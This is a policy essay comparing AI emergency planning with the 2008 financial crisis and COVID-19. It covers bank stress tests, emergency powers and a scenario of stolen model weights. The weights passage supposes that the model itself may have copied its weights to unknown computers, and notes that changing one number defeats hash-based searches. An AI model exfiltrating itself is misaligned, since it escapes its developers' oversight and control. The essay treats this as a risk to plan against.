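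A lockdown applies to everyone in the country, whereas a staged release restricts only one developer's model. A competitor can end the delay that a staged release creates by publishing an equally capable model the next day. A government that wants to rely on staged release should therefore pay for faster repairs and know how far behind competitors are.

### Reserves and money

The case for standing reserves is as strong for AI as it was for masks, because an emergency creates sudden demand for things that take a long time to produce. A hospital under attack, for example, can't train a security engineer that afternoon. The most useful reserves are probably engineers on standby contracts, spare equipment and clean copies of essential software. An AI reserve needs regular practice more than storage space, because masks last for years but an engineer's knowledge of AI models can be out of date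 within months.

The financial commitments of 2008 worked by ending a panic, and similar commitments can't stop a threat that fear did not create. Large commitments worked differently during COVID-19. In July 2020, the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, five months before regulators authorised it. The companies could prepare to produce doses during the trials, knowing they had a buyer if the vaccine succeeded.

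Promising to buy countermeasures in advance also makes sense for AI emergencies. A government could, for example, promise to buy safer replacements for old hospital software so that companies start building them now. But it has to make the promise long before the emergency, because countermeasures still take months to make even when the promise speeds them up.

### The 2009 bank stress tests

The 2009 US bank stress tests are a tempting model for AI because officials used them to find and publish hidden weaknesses, and confidence improved. The Federal Reserve describes the design in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The tests covered the 19 largest US bank holding companies, which held two thirds of the banking system's assets. Each bank estimated its losses and income for 2009 and 2010 under two scenarios, the average forecast and a deeper slump. Supervisors then checked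 the estimates against their own.

To pass, a bank had to end 2010 with enough capital even in the deeper slump. One of the two requirements was that common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, equal at least 4 per cent of the bank's assets, weighted for risk. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would therefore need $4 billion of common equity. If it started with $6 billion, lost $9 billion and earned $5 billion, it would have $2 billion left and would have to raise another $2 billion.

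In the more severe scenario of the 2009 US bank stress test, the 19 banks would have lost about $600 billion. Their losses on loans would have reached 9.1 per cent over two years, a higher rate than American banks suffered in the 1930s. Nine banks already had enough capital, but the other ten were short by a total of $185 billion at the end of 2008. By the time the results were published in May 2009, asset sales, changes to the banks' capital and better earnings had cut the shortfall to $74.6 billion.

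The ten banks had a month to write a plan and six months to carry it out. If private investors refused, the Treasury's Capital Assistance Program would provide the capital. The Treasury already owned $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 banks and was willing to consider exchanging them for preferred shares that could be converted into common equity.

The Treasury closed the programme that November without investing any money, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Nine of the ten banks had raised the money privately. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, got $3.8 billion from a different public programme. The Federal Reserve (2009) reported that the ten banks' common equity rose by more than $77 billion in total.

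Bernanke (2013), in *Stress Testing Banks*, calls the stress tests one of the critical turning points of the crisis. But he also lists the emergency loans, guarantees and public capital that came before them. Bank shares had also begun to recover in March, two months before the results. The tests probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the recovery they caused.

### Whether bad news can reassure without a backstop

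Some observers warned beforehand that publishing the bank stress test results could backfire, an official recalled in a 2010 speech published by the BIS, an institution owned by central banks. Clark, a Federal Reserve official who worked on the tests, later told YPFS (2022), a Yale programme on financial stability, that success was "far from a foregone conclusion". The staff had refused to fix a favourable outcome in advance, so they did not know what they would find, and Clark was glad of the Treasury's programme.

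*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) uses a mathematical model to explain the danger of revealing which banks are weak. Suppose seven of ten banks are sound and three are weak, but lenders can't tell which. They may charge every bank so much that even the sound ones stop borrowing. Naming the three weak banks lets the other seven borrow again, but it also gives the weak banks' depositors a reason to withdraw their money.

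A government that can afford to protect those depositors can publish honest test results, while a poorer government has a reason to run a test that reveals little. The model implies that the richer government may even spend less on rescues, because honest results restart private lending. The American programme that closed without making an investment fits this well.

Europe's stress tests offer a rough comparison with the American one. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* calculates that the European tests in 2009, 2010 and 2011 assumed a larger shock to economic growth, relative to past variation, than the American test. They still failed to reassure investors. Ireland asked for a bailout about four months after the 2010 results, and the banks Dexia and Bankia passed in 2011 but needed major restructuring within months. European governments had not agreed on a collective backstop before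 any of the three tests.

Investors had another good reason to doubt Europe's tests, which largely ignored the possibility that governments would default on their bonds. Spain is a closer comparison. In June 2012 it published an estimate of its banks' needs without details of who would pay, and investors were unconvinced. Confidence improved after Spain signed an agreement for European funding in July, but Mario Draghi also promised to preserve the euro that month, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the agreement.

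Good test results can reassure people even without a backstop, since the nine American banks with enough capital would have looked safer without one. But publishing results without a backstop could make matters worse for the institutions that fail. If a health ministry tested 100 hospitals against AI-assisted attacks and named the 12 that failed, it would give criminals a list of targets. Money would help those hospitals too slowly, so their backstop would be a team of engineers who start work before the ministry publishes the names.

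The American timetable would still be worth copying. A hospital that failed the test could have a month to write a repair plan and six months to complete it, with government engineers ready to step in if it couldn't find its own. The ministry would publish national totals immediately and individual results only after the repairs. Applying the same test to a frontier developer's model would also require the power to suspend that model. Otherwise the public would learn that a model was dangerous and have no reason to think anyone would act.

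### A model's weights on unknown computers

Suppose a frontier developer discovers at eleven on a Friday night that somebody has copied a model's weights to a rented server and from there to computers nobody can identify. It might have been a foreign agency, a criminal gang or the model itself. If the weights take up one terabyte, each copy takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second, or 13 minutes at ten gigabits a second.

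| Playbook | Step | Use against the copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Summon the firms that matter | Useful: the cloud company can freeze the server and save its records |
| 2008 | Lend to sound firms | Stops being useful here: no loan brings back a copy |
| 2008 | Guarantee debts | Useful only if depositors panic |
| COVID-19 | Identify the threat | Useful: the developer still has the original model to test |
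| COVID-19 | Restrict contact | Useful for some days: hospitals and power companies can disconnect exposed systems |
| COVID-19 | Trace and isolate | Stops being useful here, once one copy is out of reach |
| COVID-19 | Vaccinate | Patches protect some software but do not disable the copies |

The methods used in 2008 are most useful in the first hours of an AI emergency. Officials could call the heads of the cloud companies at night, much as they brought rival banks together in 2008, and the call could stop a transfer halfway. The later measures in 2008 were mainly financial. A stress test of the organisations most exposed to attack could still help, but the American stress test of banks took twelve weeks from announcement to results.

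The pandemic playbook stays useful for longer than the 2008 one. Its practice of sharing information openly also helps when an AI model is stolen, if the developer chooses the right information to share. The developer could send every cloud company the hash of the stolen file, a short string that identifies it, so that they can search for the file without receiving the model's weights. A thief could defeat this search by changing a single number in the file, which would change the hash, so investigators would also have to look for unusual use of powerful chips.

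Tracing fails because an outbreak can end even if officials miss some of the cases. If each patient would infect three others and officials isolate 95 per cent of patients before they infect anyone, each case leads to only 0.15 new ones on average and the outbreak dies out. Now suppose there are 40 copies of the weights and investigators have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance that they find all 40 is

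0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

On average, investigators would miss two copies. Even with a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy, they would find all of them only about two times in three. This calculation treats the searches as independent. If the thief hid every copy in the same way, investigators would be more likely to find all of them, but if they missed any, they would probably miss more.

Nobody yet knows who took the weights, so officials face the same problem as RAND's players. They could start with steps that help whoever the thief is, such as isolating the server and strengthening critical systems. If some copies are beyond reach, the developer has less reason to restrict the model to a few partners. Giving many more defenders access over the weekend might help fix some flaws before the thief finds them.

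### The dispute over concentrated authority

People who favour concentrated authority can point to those 13 minutes, because a legislature can't debate a transfer that ends before its members wake up. Wilkinson and colleagues also count concentrated authority among the four conditions behind the lasting reforms that followed 2008. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which players faced a Chinese crash programme and an American company's claim to have reached AGI. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

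The same exercise shows why others object. Some players thought the main danger was falling behind China and wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. If one official decides, national policy depends on which of these views that official holds, and bypassing the normal procedures leaves out people who might object.

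Concentrated authority led to errors in both crises. In 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York let banks that had bought protection from the insurer AIG recover about $62 billion, the full face value of their contracts. An official watchdog later criticised the New York Fed for negotiating weakly. The order that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026 was also issued quickly, and it responded to a flaw in the models' safeguards by restricting users by nationality.

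Second opinions can reduce errors with little delay. If three officials each make the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Three people can vote by phone in a few minutes. But most of the benefit disappears if all three rely on the same faulty briefing, so at least one should have technical advisers from outside the agency that raised the alarm.

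Abuse is harder to prevent because whoever holds the power may want to keep it. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree for as long as the COVID-19 emergency lasted. Parliament withdrew that power in June, but the government was ruling by decree again by November. Supporters could say the virus had returned too, so outsiders find it hard to tell a necessary renewal from an abusive one.

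The best compromise is to make an emergency power easy to start and hard to extend. One official could freeze a suspicious server immediately, two of three officials could suspend a model for a few days, and any longer measure would need approval from a court or the legislature. This keeps most of the speed that helped in 2008, because officials need speed mainly in the first hours.

The compromise is weakest when the emergency is a seizure of power. A president who could suspend every AI model except the government's own could cut the opposition, journalists and courts off from tools that the security services still used. An emergency law should therefore cover the government's models too, and let judges suspend them without the president's consent.
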